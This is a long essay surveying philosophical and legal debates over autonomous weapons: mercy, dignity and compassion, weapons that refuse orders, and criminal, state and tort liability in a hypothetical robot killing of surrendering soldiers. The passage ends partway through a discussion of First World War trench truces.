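Alex Leveringhaus, a political philosopher, argued in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) that these weapons are bad because they replace human agency with artificial agency. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, returned to the argument and answered objections to it. It runs roughly as follows:

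1. Killing an enemy soldier is often permissible without being desirable, and pity or mercy can be a good reason not to do it.
2. A person who is about to fire can act on that reason, even against orders.
3. Once an autonomous weapon has settled on a target, it carries out its programming, and nobody can revise the decision.
4. Replacing the person with the weapon therefore loses something of moral value, and anyone who favours the replacement has to show that its benefits are large enough to make up for this.

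Leveringhaus accepts that an enemy soldier has no right to be spared, so killing him with a machine does not violate his rights. But he thinks rights are only part of morality. Combatants often die because of where they happened to be rather than anything they did, and it can be better to spare such a person even when a soldier is entitled to kill him. He doesn't think soldiers should always show mercy, for example when a militia is about to massacre civilians.

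One objection is that long-range weapons removed most opportunities for mercy long ago. Heller writes that compassion is irrelevant to a bombardier at 25,000 feet and hardly more relevant to a drone operator on another continent, who sees his targets as smudges moving on a screen. Leveringhaus replies that a bomber's crew must still decide whether to release the bomb, while nobody makes such a decision after an autonomous weapon is launched. He is willing to conclude that existing weapons are worse than people assume where their operators have only nominal power to override them.

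Heller's description fits a bomber crew much better than it fits the pilot of a first-person-view drone, who watches his target until the last moment. An autonomous weapon would therefore remove little mercy if it replaced a bomber crew, but could remove a good deal if it replaced that pilot or an infantryman.

Heller also objects that mercy can do harm. Soldiers who spare an enemy can't know what he will do next, and the German at Anzio may have gone on to execute prisoners. Rare acts of mercy don't harm an army, but a side whose soldiers often refused to kill would lose, which would be bad if it was defending itself against aggression.

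*No Right To Mercy* (Zając 2020) uses a story about Ulysses Grant to show how mercy can do harm. Near the end of the American Civil War, Grant saw Confederate soldiers fleeing across a bridge and held back his artillery. He explained that he "had not the heart" to fire on them and hoped to capture them soon. Over the following week, the men he had spared fought his own troops in some of the most desperate fighting of the war, and he worried that they would escape and become guerrillas. Unlike a private, Grant knew the wider military situation and had the authority to expose his soldiers to more risk. Zając therefore expects mercy from ordinary soldiers to do more harm than good on average, provided their side's goals are good.

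That proviso limits the argument. At most one side in a war is in the right, and a soldier on the wrong side does not harm a good cause by letting an enemy live. Both sides would buy autonomous weapons, so Zając has not shown that war would be better without mercy.

Leveringhaus also assumes that a last chance to reconsider is worth having. MacIntosh (2014), in *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation of the Rule of Law*, denies that it always is. A commander may understand the situation best when she launches the weapon, and expect confusion and temptation later. If she foresaw that pity would tempt her to call off the attack, and decided to attack anyway, her pity gives her no new reason to stop, although learning that many more people will die than she expected does. MacIntosh adds that recalling a weapon requires something like a radio link, which an enemy might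 take over.

His argument works best for a weapon sent against a target the commander has already considered. It fits the case of the naked soldier badly, because nobody at headquarters had considered the German at Anzio, and the sight of him at that moment moved the British soldiers. The longer a weapon operates unattended, the more people it is likely to come across whom its commander never considered.

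### Dying by a machine's decision

Leveringhaus would accept the loss of mercy if autonomous weapons saved enough lives. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who served as the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, rejected any such trade. His argument, which Asaro and others share in part, concerns dignity in the sense of the inherent worth of every human being:

1. Every human life has a worth of its own, so deliberately taking one is acceptable only if whoever decides to do it appreciates what will be lost.
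2. A machine cannot appreciate this.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects its victim, no person weighs that particular life.
4. The victim therefore dies as an object, and this violates his dignity even if the law allowed the killing and a soldier would have made more mistakes.

Heyns wrote that each use of force requires a human being to "decide afresh" whether to kill. He also connected dignity with mercy, because he thought the most offensive part of being killed by a machine was losing any hope of a reprieve, with nobody there to feel empathy. Asaro also appeals to the inherent worth of human life, and adds that a machine's targeting decisions would be arbitrary. Zając answers that a process cannot be arbitrary if it reliably reaches the results that human legal experts would recommend. If it doesn't reach them, the weapon breaks the law, and critics can object to that without mentioning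 dignity.

Many defenders of autonomous weapons reply that bombs and shells respect dignity no better. The people under a B-52 are as faceless to its crew as a robot's victims would be to the person who launched it. Heller adds that most American drone killings came from strikes on groups of unidentified men whose behaviour fitted a pattern.

Leveringhaus, though a critic of the weapons, agrees with him here. When a soldier fires a mortar at enemy positions, often nobody can say why the shell killed one man and missed another, except that the dead man was a combatant in the wrong place. Similarly, a programmer decides that an autonomous weapon will kill enemy combatants, and the machine determines only which ones. Leveringhaus thinks either both kinds of killing threaten dignity, which would support pacifism, or neither does.

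In 2025 the political theorist Elke Schwarz and the ethicist Neil Renic published an answer to Heller. They accept that autonomous weapons have precedents but think Heller misses what the older practices had in common. A soldier who fires into a wood to find out whether the enemy is there doesn't know whom he may hit, but unlike a machine, he knows what it means to kill someone and can take responsibility for it.

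A soldier knows what killing means and a machine does not. But the commander who launches the machine also knows, and Heller suggests that the commander may feel a particular burden because the weapon is so powerful. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. Heyns thought someone must understand what killing means at the moment of each killing, while Heller thinks it is enough that someone understood it when setting the weapon its task. That may be hours before the deaths, whereas a mortar crew fires seconds before them.

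A deeper disagreement lies behind the first premise. Leveringhaus distinguishes two traditions in the ethics of killing. One, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, judges a killing by the killer's intentions. The other judges it by whether the victim had made himself liable to attack, for instance by posing an unjust threat. People in the second tradition have little reason to accept that a killer must appreciate the value of the life he takes.

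Zając argues in the second tradition. He holds that enemy soldiers have a right to be treated in a certain way, but no right to be thought of in a certain way. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser had thought it would be wrong to send into combat a sociopath who obeys every rule of war but feels nothing for the people he kills. Zając suspects that we object because we expect such a man to break the rules sooner or later. He also points out that if killing rightly requires reflecting on the worth of each enemy killed, only a tiny fraction of the soldiers who have fought well in just wars can have met that requirement.

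MacIntosh disputes that a human decision about each victim makes killing more respectful. Suppose the only way to save a large group of people is to stop a few others in a room. Someone could throw in a grenade, or could move around the room at superhuman speed with a sack of shrapnel, pushing enough pieces into some people to kill them and only enough into others to maim them. The injuries would be the same, but the second method seems more monstrous, even though it involves a separate decision about each person. MacIntosh accepts that careful individual choices are better when the people in the room differ in morally important ways, for example if one is a psychopath and another is unlikely to harm anyone again.

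MacIntosh also disputes Heyns's account of what the victim loses. A person killed by a human, he argues, may suffer from knowing that the killer could take pity on him and will not. He compares death by machine to death in a natural disaster, which he thinks is easier to bear because there is no one to plead with and no one's contempt to face. But Heyns valued the hope of mercy, and MacIntosh's example is a person whose hope has just failed, so which death is worse probably depends on how often pleading works.

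Paul Scharre, an American writer on military technology, calls the whole objection "almost bizarre", because war has no tradition of giving enemies a dignified death. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* replies that Scharre misses the point, because the concern is not that robots kill more horribly than people do. That seems a fair defence of Heyns's first three premises, but his supporters still have to explain why the same reasoning doesn't condemn artillery.

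### Compassion as a restraint

Human Rights Watch (2012) objected early on that autonomous weapons would lack the human qualities that act as a check on killing civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) gives the argument in more detail:

1. People feel compassion for one another and are generally reluctant to kill.
2. These feelings hold soldiers back from killing civilians, the wounded and people who are surrendering, and from killing anyone needlessly.
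3. Machines do not have these feelings.
4. Replacing soldiers with machines therefore weakens a restraint that protects people in war.

This is a prediction about behaviour, so evidence could refute it. The studies Human Rights Watch relies on mostly concern soldiers' reluctance to kill enemy combatants, a finding others dispute. The organisation says it is "reasonable to assume" that soldiers are even more reluctant to kill civilians and the wounded.

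Human Rights Watch also argues that compassion has a place in the law through the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that keeps people under the protection of the "principles of humanity" in cases the treaties do not cover. It says people treat each other humanely because they feel compassion and empathy, so machines would have great difficulty complying with those principles. But this explains why people behave humanely and does not show that a machine could never treat people humanely without those feelings.

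The American roboticist Ronald Arkin predicts the opposite. He argues that designers can leave out the emotions that cloud soldiers' judgment or lead to anger and frustration. A machine has no fear of dying, so it has no reason to shoot first when a situation is unclear, and it would not try to avenge dead friends. Heyns conceded that these weapons would not act out of revenge, panic, spite or prejudice, and Human Rights Watch grants that the point has some merit.

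Heller adds that compassion cannot save a civilian whom a soldier has mistaken for an enemy. He cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused half of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. When soldiers deliberately massacre civilians, compassion has failed. In his view, the critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his temper, although decades of psychological research show that people judge badly under fear, fatigue and uncertainty.

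Schwarz and Renic reply that the critics' argument does not depend on such a soldier. People wrote the laws of war for flawed human beings who can still understand vulnerability and violent death, so it is reasonable to doubt that these laws will work for machines that understand neither. They also accuse Heller of idealising the machine. To support his claim that machines recognise objects as well as people do, he cites a Chinese company's figure of 94.78% accuracy at classifying photographs of consumer goods. His claim that machines can tell real guns from fake ones relies on a figure of nearly 95% from a promotional video for a scanner meant for shopping malls and hotels.

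Schwarz and Renic would rather compare soldiers with military AI as armies use it now. Their example is Maven, a decision-support system whose users may have to approve as many as 80 targets in an hour. Maven keeps a person in the loop, so it is weak evidence about what an autonomous weapon would do. It is better evidence about what armies want from AI, in this case speed. Heller has good reason to call compassion an unreliable safeguard, but he hasn't shown that machines would be a better one. Schwarz and Renic call the belief that machines eventually will be better "an article of faith".

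### Mercy as a rule

Armies give their troops rules of engagement, which are orders about when they may fire and can be stricter than the law. An engineer could write such a rule to cover the Anzio case, forbidding a machine to attack a person who is in the open, holds no weapon and is doing nothing hostile. A machine with this rule would have spared the German without any debate.

There is some reason to expect armies to give machines rules that are more generous to the enemy than the rules they give soldiers. A robot has no life to protect, so Zając thinks it could more often take risks to capture an enemy or use non-lethal force. MacIntosh partly agrees, but warns that such machines will be very expensive and that losing one may lead to more deaths later. A commander might then have nearly as much reason to protect a robot as to protect a soldier.

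For the man in the open, the rule may be better than mercy, because his life no longer depends on the mood of whoever finds him. The machine is no more merciful than a shell that fails to explode, but the person who wrote the rule might be. When Grant spared a whole crowd with one order, the mercy was his and not that of the gunners who obeyed. But Grant was looking at the men on the bridge, while the author of a rule has only a type of person in mind. The machine will kill anyone outside that type, even if the sight of him might have moved a soldier to spare him.

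Heyns feared that machines built to meet minimum standards would lack the human capacity to rise above them. Engineers can address part of this fear by giving the machine a merciful rule that sets the standard above the legal minimum. But the machine still cannot go beyond that rule for someone the rule's author did not foresee, and Leveringhaus's objection applies to every such case.

Enemies can also learn a rule. If machines spare unarmed men in the open, unarmed men will start to carry messages and supplies across open ground, and the army will be tempted to narrow the rule, much as it might respond to false surrenders. A soldier's pity is harder to exploit because nobody can count on it. If states made the rule binding, they would remove this temptation, but sparing the man would then be a legal duty, like accepting a surrender, rather than mercy.

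An army that shared the sergeant's view would never adopt the rule. Even an army that adopted the rule could delete it from every machine with a software update, but could not remove pity from its soldiers that way.

### Weapons that refuse orders

Human Rights Watch warns that autonomous weapons could be perfect tools for a leader who wants to attack civilians, because even hardened troops may turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people. Heller replies that engineers could build in the basic rules of war so that no operator or commander could override them. Arkin's proposed design stores the permanent legal limits in the robot's long-term memory, and changing them requires special two-key permission. Such a weapon would not attack anyone it had identified as a civilian, whatever its orders.

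An army has good reasons to buy such a weapon. The block would stop a vengeful sergeant from using the machine on a village, but it would do much less to stop a government that wanted the village destroyed. The government could appoint the people who hold both keys, or order its engineers to classify every man in the village as a combatant.

Heller argues that soldiers seem far more likely to carry out illegal orders than to disobey them, so replacing them with machines would remove only a weak safeguard. Even if he is right, a government has to find many soldiers willing to take part in a massacre, whereas with machines it may need only a few engineers and officers.

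It is much harder to imagine an army buying a weapon that refuses *lawful* orders. The American military ethicist George Lucas writes that unmanned systems don't need to be ethical, only "safe and reliable" and programmed to follow the law. A machine that sometimes refused to attack lawful targets would fail that requirement, and the buyer would probably ask the manufacturer to fix it. Armies don't want soldiers to refuse lawful orders either, but they have to recruit human beings, who are able to refuse.

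Soldiers who believe their country is fighting an unjust war may refuse to take part, and a machine will not. Zając regards the loss of this ability to refuse as a valid concern. He classes it as an argument about consequences, because the danger is that wars become easier to start and dictators harder to remove.

### If the machine never broke the law

If engineers built a weapon that never attacked anyone the law protects, Human Rights Watch's prediction about civilians would fail, because no human army has such a record. Asaro's complaint about arbitrary targeting would fail too, if Zając has interpreted it correctly. The worry about abusive leaders would remain if anyone could alter the software. Even if nobody could, a state could use the weapon in an unjust war, where it would lawfully kill soldiers defending their own country.

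A weapon that never broke the law would still shoot the German at Anzio, so Leveringhaus's argument still holds. But he accepts that the lives a weapon saves could outweigh the loss of mercy, and they would be most likely to do so with a weapon like this. Zając concludes that the argument from mercy is the only dignity-based argument that is both valid and distinct from other objections, but that it is too weak to justify a global ban.

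Heyns's argument would still apply in full, since he held that no level of technical competence could justify these weapons. Heller grants that nobody can refute such a position, only accept or reject its premises. Accepting them means forbidding these weapons even if soldiers would kill more civilians in their place. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who share some of Heyns's unease, doubt this is right when the difference in deaths is large. They think reducing civilian deaths in a war from 10,000 to 1,000 might well override their own objection.

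The case for autonomous weapons depends even more on performance. A machine's freedom from fear and anger is no reason to use it if it kills more civilians than frightened and angry soldiers would. Heller himself requires the weapons to match the conduct of human soldiers.

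## Who answers in law for an unlawful killing by a machine

Even a weapon that treated the enemy better than soldiers do would sometimes kill someone who should have been spared. Sparrow (2007) argued in *Killer Robots* that it may then be unfair to blame anyone, and that this makes it wrong to use such weapons. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004, writing about learning machines in general.

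Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine has not malfunctioned. It understands the situation and has reasons for what it does, perhaps that prisoners would be too much of a burden to guard. A pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who could be tried when there is no pilot.

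The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong people, in which case the army accepted the risk. If the machine learns from experience, it may also do things that they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander seems a better candidate, because armies already hold officers responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. But if the machine really chooses its target, as a shell does not, the commander would take the blame for a decision he did not make. The machine itself could be punished only if it could suffer, and Sparrow doubts that a machine ever will. If one could, its life would matter as much as a soldier's, so there would be no point in sending it to war to spare him.

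Sparrow holds that fighting justly requires someone to answer for each death. Otherwise an army treats its enemies like vermin, and their families never learn who killed them or why. He allows for accidents, so he objects only to weapons for which typically no one can be held responsible. His argument also requires that the machine choose in a strong sense, acting on beliefs and aims that it can revise. In 2007 he accepted that existing weapons raised no more difficulty than other long-range weapons. A robot that mistakes raised hands for an aimed rifle is therefore a much less clear example of the problem than his aircraft.

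Sparrow's most doubtful premise is that if the machine chose, nobody else can be responsible for the choice. Criminal law does not apply this rule to people, since someone who hires a killer is guilty of the murder along with the killer. The commander in Sparrow's example never wanted a massacre, which is a good reason to judge him differently from someone who hires a killer, but that reason has nothing to do with whether the machine was autonomous.

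Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to be blamed for them. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, disagree with Sparrow and think the comparison supports holding the people who deploy the weapons responsible. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and armed them, is plainly responsible for the people they killed. Similarly, someone who gives a learner driver the car keys and lets him drive alone is negligent.

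This works when deploying the weapon was careless, but Simpson and Müller accept that a smaller gap remains when it was not. Engineers design a bridge to withstand floods up to some limit, and nobody is to blame if a once-in-300-years flood destroys it. A weapon could likewise meet a demanding standard and still kill some civilians. Simpson and Müller would permit such a weapon only if it put civilians at less risk than human soldiers would, and if that risk were as low as is technically feasible. Nobody would be to blame for the remaining deaths, though someone might owe compensation, as a drug company may for the rare side effects of a useful drug. One side's civilians would still bear a risk while the other side's soldiers bore none, which may seem unfair, but Simpson and Müller reply that both groups would be safer than before.

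In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing write a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. This might work for a minister who promised to resign, but a criminal court does not convict people just because they agreed to accept responsibility.

### Six soldiers and a robot

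Suppose an army sends a ground robot to patrol two kilometres of trenches for four hours. An operator activates it on a captain's order and turns to other work. Six enemy soldiers leave their rifles behind, climb out and raise their hands, and the robot shoots them all, though nobody wanted surrendering men to die. A programmer at a private company wrote its recognition software four years before the war and trained it mostly on pictures of men in summer uniform. The six are wearing hooded winter smocks, and the software misreads their outlines.

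States in the Geneva talks have agreed that people must remain responsible for the use of weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". But *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) points out that states have paid much less attention to how a court would hold anyone responsible.

### The operator

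A crime normally requires both an act and a guilty state of mind. In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, Paola Gaeta (2024) agrees with Wood that whoever uses the weapon carries out the attack, and adds that this is true even if the weapon malfunctions. She rejects some theorists' view that a machine's movements can themselves be criminal acts, a view that might suggest that the robot killed the six and the operator did not. She mentions a California case in which a court convicted a driver whose Tesla, on Autopilot, ran a red light and killed two people. His conviction is weak evidence about an operator whose orders allow him to look away, because the driver had a duty to keep watching the road.

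The state of mind is much harder to prove. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. A person intends a death if he means to cause it or knows that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events", which judges at the International Criminal Court have interpreted as virtual certainty. To be guilty of killing someone who has surrendered, he must also have been aware of the facts that protected the victim. The operator didn't know the six were there, so the Court could not convict him.

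The answer is less clear if he knew that the robot might make such a mistake. A person is reckless if he sees that a result is possible, accepts this and goes ahead. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. As Gaeta reads the judgment, the attack itself had to be intentional, but recklessness about whether the victims were civilians was enough. The International Criminal Court's rules seem to require intent on both points. According to Marta Bo, whom Gaeta quotes, whether most indiscriminate attacks are crimes under the Court's Statute depends on whether "intentional" covers the most serious risk-taking. Bo and colleagues regard the dispute as unresolved.

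Most of this dispute concerns civilians. Recklessness is even harder to use when the victims are surrendered soldiers, because Additional Protocol I defines the grave breach as attacking someone "in the knowledge that he is hors de combat". A prosecutor might instead charge the wilful killing of prisoners of war. Rebecca Crootof (2016) writes in *War Torts* that the Yugoslavia tribunal counted recklessness as sufficient for grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions. But the six would have to have been prisoners already, and it is doubtful whether a soldier becomes a prisoner by raising his hands to an unattended robot.

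National law can punish lesser degrees of fault than the law of war crimes does. American military law, for example, punishes dereliction of duty and involuntary manslaughter through culpable negligence. A court-martial might convict an operator who skipped a required check, though of a much less serious offence than a war crime.

An operator who was watching, saw the raised hands and had time to stop the robot would be in a different position, because he would have known the person was surrendering. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, a reply to Heller, Bo (2025) expects the law to shift towards punishing such failures to act. She also warns against blaming whoever sits nearest to the machine. In aviation, pilots continued to get the blame for accidents even as automated systems took over more of the flying.

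### The captain

The captain's legal responsibility is hard to establish because he only sent out an imperfect machine. If he had wanted no survivors and had ordered the surrender recogniser switched off, he would be guilty of murder, and nobody would claim there was a gap in accountability.

Command responsibility, set out in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, makes a military commander liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he failed to control them properly, knew or should have known about the crimes, and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than Article 30 sets, and Bo notes that many people think the commander's liability closes the gap. But Article 28 requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and here the robot cannot commit one and the operator has not done so. Alessandra Spadaro's 2023 article *A Weapon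 is No Subordinate* makes this objection. Article 28 would apply if the operator had watched the men surrender and let the robot fire, and the captain had found out and done nothing.

Another route treats the captain as the killer. Article 25 covers a person who commits a crime "through another person", whether or not that other person is guilty. In 2008, in the case against the Congolese militia leaders Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo, judges at the Court accepted that a leader can do this through an organisation. He must control the organisation, and its members must be so easy to replace that someone will carry out his orders almost automatically. The American lawyer Jens David Ohlin, in *The Combatant's Stance* (2016), looked to this kind of liability as a model for commanders who use autonomous weapons.

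The comparison answers Sparrow well, because the law holds a militia's leader responsible as a perpetrator even though its members can think and choose far better than any robot. But the comparison is less useful for convicting the captain. A robot is not "another person", and if it is only a weapon, as Gaeta believes, the prosecutor needs no special doctrine to show that the captain used it. More importantly, the leader of an apparatus must intend the crimes it commits, so the prosecutor still has to prove what the captain knew.

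Test results could help prove what the captain knew. Suppose he had read that the robot fails to recognise one surrender in ten. If he expected one man to surrender, he took a 10% risk, far short of virtual certainty. If he expected sixty to surrender, and the errors were independent, there was a 99.8% chance that the robot would shoot at least one of them. A prosecutor could argue that he knew this would happen in the ordinary course of events. It is unclear whether a court would accept such knowledge when the captain did not know which men would die.

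Gaeta suggests that someone who attacks with a weapon that has already hit the wrong targets may have the necessary intent. If the captain learns why the six died and sends the same robot against men in the same smocks the next morning, he will find it harder to claim that he did not foresee the result.

### The programmer

Bo's *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* examines when a programmer's work counts in law as the cause of an unlawful killing by a machine. Courts usually begin by asking whether the death would have happened without that work. That test alone would cover almost everyone who had worked on the robot, so legal systems narrow it, often by also requiring that the harm was foreseeable. Bo looks at whether the programmer could understand and foresee the risk, and whether guarding against it was part of the job.

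The missing winter pictures could well meet this test if the company was selling to an army that fights in snow. If the pictures were there but someone else had labelled them wrongly, Bo would consider that person's liability instead. If the enemy had fed the robot false sensor data, the programmer's liability would depend on whether that kind of attack was foreseeable and preventable. Bo assumes that programmers don't yet owe a duty of care over the reliability of systems trained on unlabelled data, because they don't know enough about it. That assumption will become harder to defend as they gain experience.

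The four years before the war raise a separate problem. A war crime must take place in the context of an armed conflict and be associated with it. Gaeta concludes that programmers generally cannot commit one, because they usually work in peacetime, with no particular war in mind. Bo replies that a programmer's control begins when they write the code and continues for as long as the code determines what the weapon does. She adds that programmers may have to update a weapon or change its target settings during a war. A programmer who sent the robot a faulty update in the second month of fighting would find it much harder to argue that he was outside the conflict. Prosecutors would still have to prove intent and knowledge under Article 30, and negligence would not be enough.

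Aiding a crime is no easier to prove. Article 25 covers someone who provides the means for a crime, but only if he does so "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Someone else must also have committed the crime, so the rule does not apply if neither the operator nor the captain did. It would apply to a programmer who, at a general's request, disabled the surrender recogniser so that the army could kill prisoners.

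Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. Gaeta also suggests that if this duty extended to the individuals who develop and acquire weapons, they might be criminally liable for a serious failure to check. She says lawyers have yet to explore this idea.

### The company and the contractor defence

The International Criminal Court cannot try a company or a robot. National prosecutors can charge companies in some countries, but a civilian case shows that they may prefer to charge an individual. In 2018 an Uber test car in autonomous mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators found failings by both the safety driver and Uber. Bo recounts that prosecutors charged the driver and dropped the investigation of the company.

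The families of the six could try to sue for damages. If the manufacturer were American, they would probably meet the government-contractor defence. It goes back to the death of David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot who drowned in 1983 after a crash off Virginia. His father claimed that the design was defective because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a supplier of military equipment is not liable for a design defect under state law if three conditions hold:

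- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that choosing a military design involves trade-offs, such as between safety and combat effectiveness, that the law leaves to the government. If suppliers had to pay for those choices, they would charge the government more to cover the cost.

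The defence closely resembles Sparrow's point that programmers who disclose a weapon's limits pass responsibility to its user. The company would probably be safe if it told the army that the recogniser was unreliable with people in winter clothing and the army bought it anyway, but it would lose the defence if it knew and kept quiet. The condition about specifications may be harder to apply to trained software. An army can specify that a robot must recognise 90% of surrenders, but it does not design the millions of numerical settings that produce this result. A judge would have to decide whether approving a performance requirement amounts to approving a design.

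The families would face other obstacles. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which had the Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Relatives sued the United States and the companies that built Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992) a federal appeals court dismissed their claims, partly because nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people the military directs force against in combat. Foreigners can also sue in American courts over a few serious breaches of international law, but Crootof notes that the Supreme Court has largely confined such suits to claims with a strong connection to the United States.

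### The state

A state is responsible under international law for what its organs do, including its armed forces, even when they exceed their instructions. It remains responsible even if none of its people was guilty. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I also makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its forces and requires it to pay compensation "if the case demands".

The legal scholar Bérénice Boutin thinks autonomous weapons undermine this rule. If nobody can intervene after activation, she argues, the link between human conduct and the unlawful attack may be too weak. She would therefore treat the weapon as operating under the state's direction and control. Gaeta considers this unnecessary and even dangerous, because it invites states to blame unpredictable software. Attributing an act to a state does not require tracing its physical causes. Soldiers deployed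 the robot as part of their duties, so the attack counts as an act of the state.

Gaeta seems right about this, but a court would still have to decide whether the state broke a rule. Some lawyers hold that the law of targeting permits honest and reasonable mistakes. Gaeta disagrees about many of its rules, including the ban on attacking civilians. On surrender, the words "should be" in Article 41 are open to argument, and the state could claim that nobody could reasonably have recognised that the six were surrendering. That claim should fail unless the court judged the state by what the robot's software could detect.

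The victims' families may gain little even if the state is plainly responsible. They usually can't sue a foreign state in their own courts over what its army did in a war, as the International Court of Justice confirmed in 2012 in a dispute between Germany and Italy. Their government could bring a claim, but only before a court whose jurisdiction the other state had accepted.

### War torts

Crootof proposes developing this kind of liability. She expects autonomous weapons to cause disasters that nobody intended, such as sinking a cruise ship, because complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another will inevitably have accidents, given enough time. She thinks the weapons are too useful to ban, and that it would be wrong to convict people who acted neither intentionally nor recklessly.

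Crootof's model is tort law, under which people who have suffered a wrongful injury can claim compensation without proving a crime. Modern tort law developed during the Industrial Revolution, when machines began to injure large numbers of strangers by accident. A "war tort" would be a serious violation of the laws of war for which the state has to answer. For autonomous weapons, Crootof argues for strict liability, under which a victim does not have to prove fault.

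The families of the six would then need to show only that the men had surrendered and that the robot killed them. The army would have a financial reason to test its robots in winter. But states have shown little interest in such schemes. Crootof points out that they have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for environmental damage, and that few have entered into force. Payment would also leave part of Sparrow's demand unmet, because the families might not learn who made the fatal decision or why. A rich army might come to treat compensation as a running cost. Crootof proposes war torts as a complement to criminal law.

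### Accidents with human soldiers

Heller objects that war already has an accountability gap. A soldier who fires on a vehicle he mistakes for an enemy tank commits no war crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller thinks autonomous weapons raise a special concern only if they widen this gap. He expects them to narrow it, because he thinks they will misidentify fewer targets.

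Bo accepts that the gap exists but not that it is inevitable. She thinks the word "mistake" often hides failures by a whole organisation. She cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how everyone involved in an air strike can disown the result. The person who prepared the target blames pressure from the commander, and the commander blames the intelligence. AI adds more people to this chain, including the people who label data and test software. Bo also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison, because there are no good statistics on how often soldiers make such errors.

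Heller's comparison works well for a pilot who fires at a blurred shape, but poorly for a robot that kills six men with their hands up in front of its camera. A soldier in the robot's place would have seen that they were surrendering, and if he had fired anyway, he would have had the knowledge that Article 30 requires. When the robot kills them, the deaths are an accident. But the robot would never shoot prisoners out of revenge, so some murders would not happen. An army that switched to robots could therefore commit fewer unlawful killings but have nobody to hold responsible for a larger share of them.

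### What is left of the gap

Small changes to the facts make a large difference to who is liable for the six deaths.

| What happened | Is anyone criminally liable? | Is the state responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| The captain had the surrender recogniser switched off so that nobody would survive | Yes: the captain, and anyone who knowingly carried out the plan | Yes |
| The operator saw the raised hands and chose not to stop the robot | Probably the operator; also the captain, if he found out and did nothing | Yes |
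| The captain knew that winter clothing confused the robot and took the risk | Disputed under international law; possibly manslaughter under national law | Very probably |
| Nobody had tested the robot in winter clothing, though someone should have | Not under the Rome Statute; possibly a lesser national offence | Very probably |
| The robot had passed thorough tests and failed for a reason nobody could have foreseen | No | Disputed |

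Only an unforeseeable failure leaves nobody to blame. More criminal laws would not help, because there is no culprit when everyone has taken proper care. By Sparrow's own argument, such deaths are tolerable as long as they remain exceptional. His argument would be much stronger if armies fielded machines that killed for reasons of their own, or if unforeseeable failures became routine.

If a commander recklessly risked lives, or people failed to test the weapon, somebody deserves blame, but international criminal law may not hold that person liable. States could narrow this gap in the law by criminalising the reckless use of a weapon. Ohlin is uneasy about treating a reckless commander the same as one who meant to kill, and according to Crootof he suggests a graduated scheme of offences. Crootof thinks there are good reasons not to extend criminal liability to negligence as well.

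If the captain or the operator knew that surrendering men would die, the existing law is good enough, and he would escape punishment only because nobody investigated or could prove what he knew, which is also how human soldiers escape it. Bo reports that nobody has yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon, and partly blames a lack of political will for the scarcity of cases about unlawful attacks of any kind. Bo and colleagues note that digital logs may help investigators trace a decision to a person, but that opaque software may prevent them from explaining what happened. A prosecutor could use a log showing that the operator had the video open when the six raised their hands to convict him, if his army kept the log and released it.

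## What soldiers have done when they could spare an enemy

Critics of autonomous weapons want a person at the trigger mainly because they expect him to hold his fire when he should. Heller disagrees with them and would accept the weapons once they match the conduct of human soldiers. Both positions depend on how soldiers treat an enemy at their mercy, but the evidence is skewed toward killings, because shooting a prisoner leaves a body and sometimes a witness. A soldier's decision not to fire usually leaves no evidence, and the man he spared may never find out about it.

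### Truces in the trenches

Some of the best evidence of restraint comes from the First World War. The sociologist Tony Ashworth's *Trench Warfare 1914–1918* (1980) uses soldiers' letters, diaries and memoirs to describe a "live and let live" system between opposing trenches. Units left each other alone at mealtimes, sent out patrols that avoided one another, and shelled the same spot at the same hour so that everyone could take cover. Ashworth estimated that such arrangements held during about a third of the periods British divisions spent in the line. Commanders on both sides opposed them, so soldiers disguised them as ordinary fighting, and official records probably missed many.

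The political scientist Robert Axelrod later explained these truces as a repeated game. Dollery and Parsons (2007) set out his reasoning in *Niall Ferguson’s Political Economy Approach to Prisoner Taking and Prisoner Killing*. In each round, each unit either holds its fire or shoots to kill, without knowing what the other will do. The points below only rank the outcomes.

| | Enemy unit holds fire | Enemy unit shoots |
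|---|---|---|
| **Own unit holds fire** | 3 points each | Own unit 0, enemy 5 |
| **Own unit shoots** | Own unit 5, enemy 0 | 1 point each |

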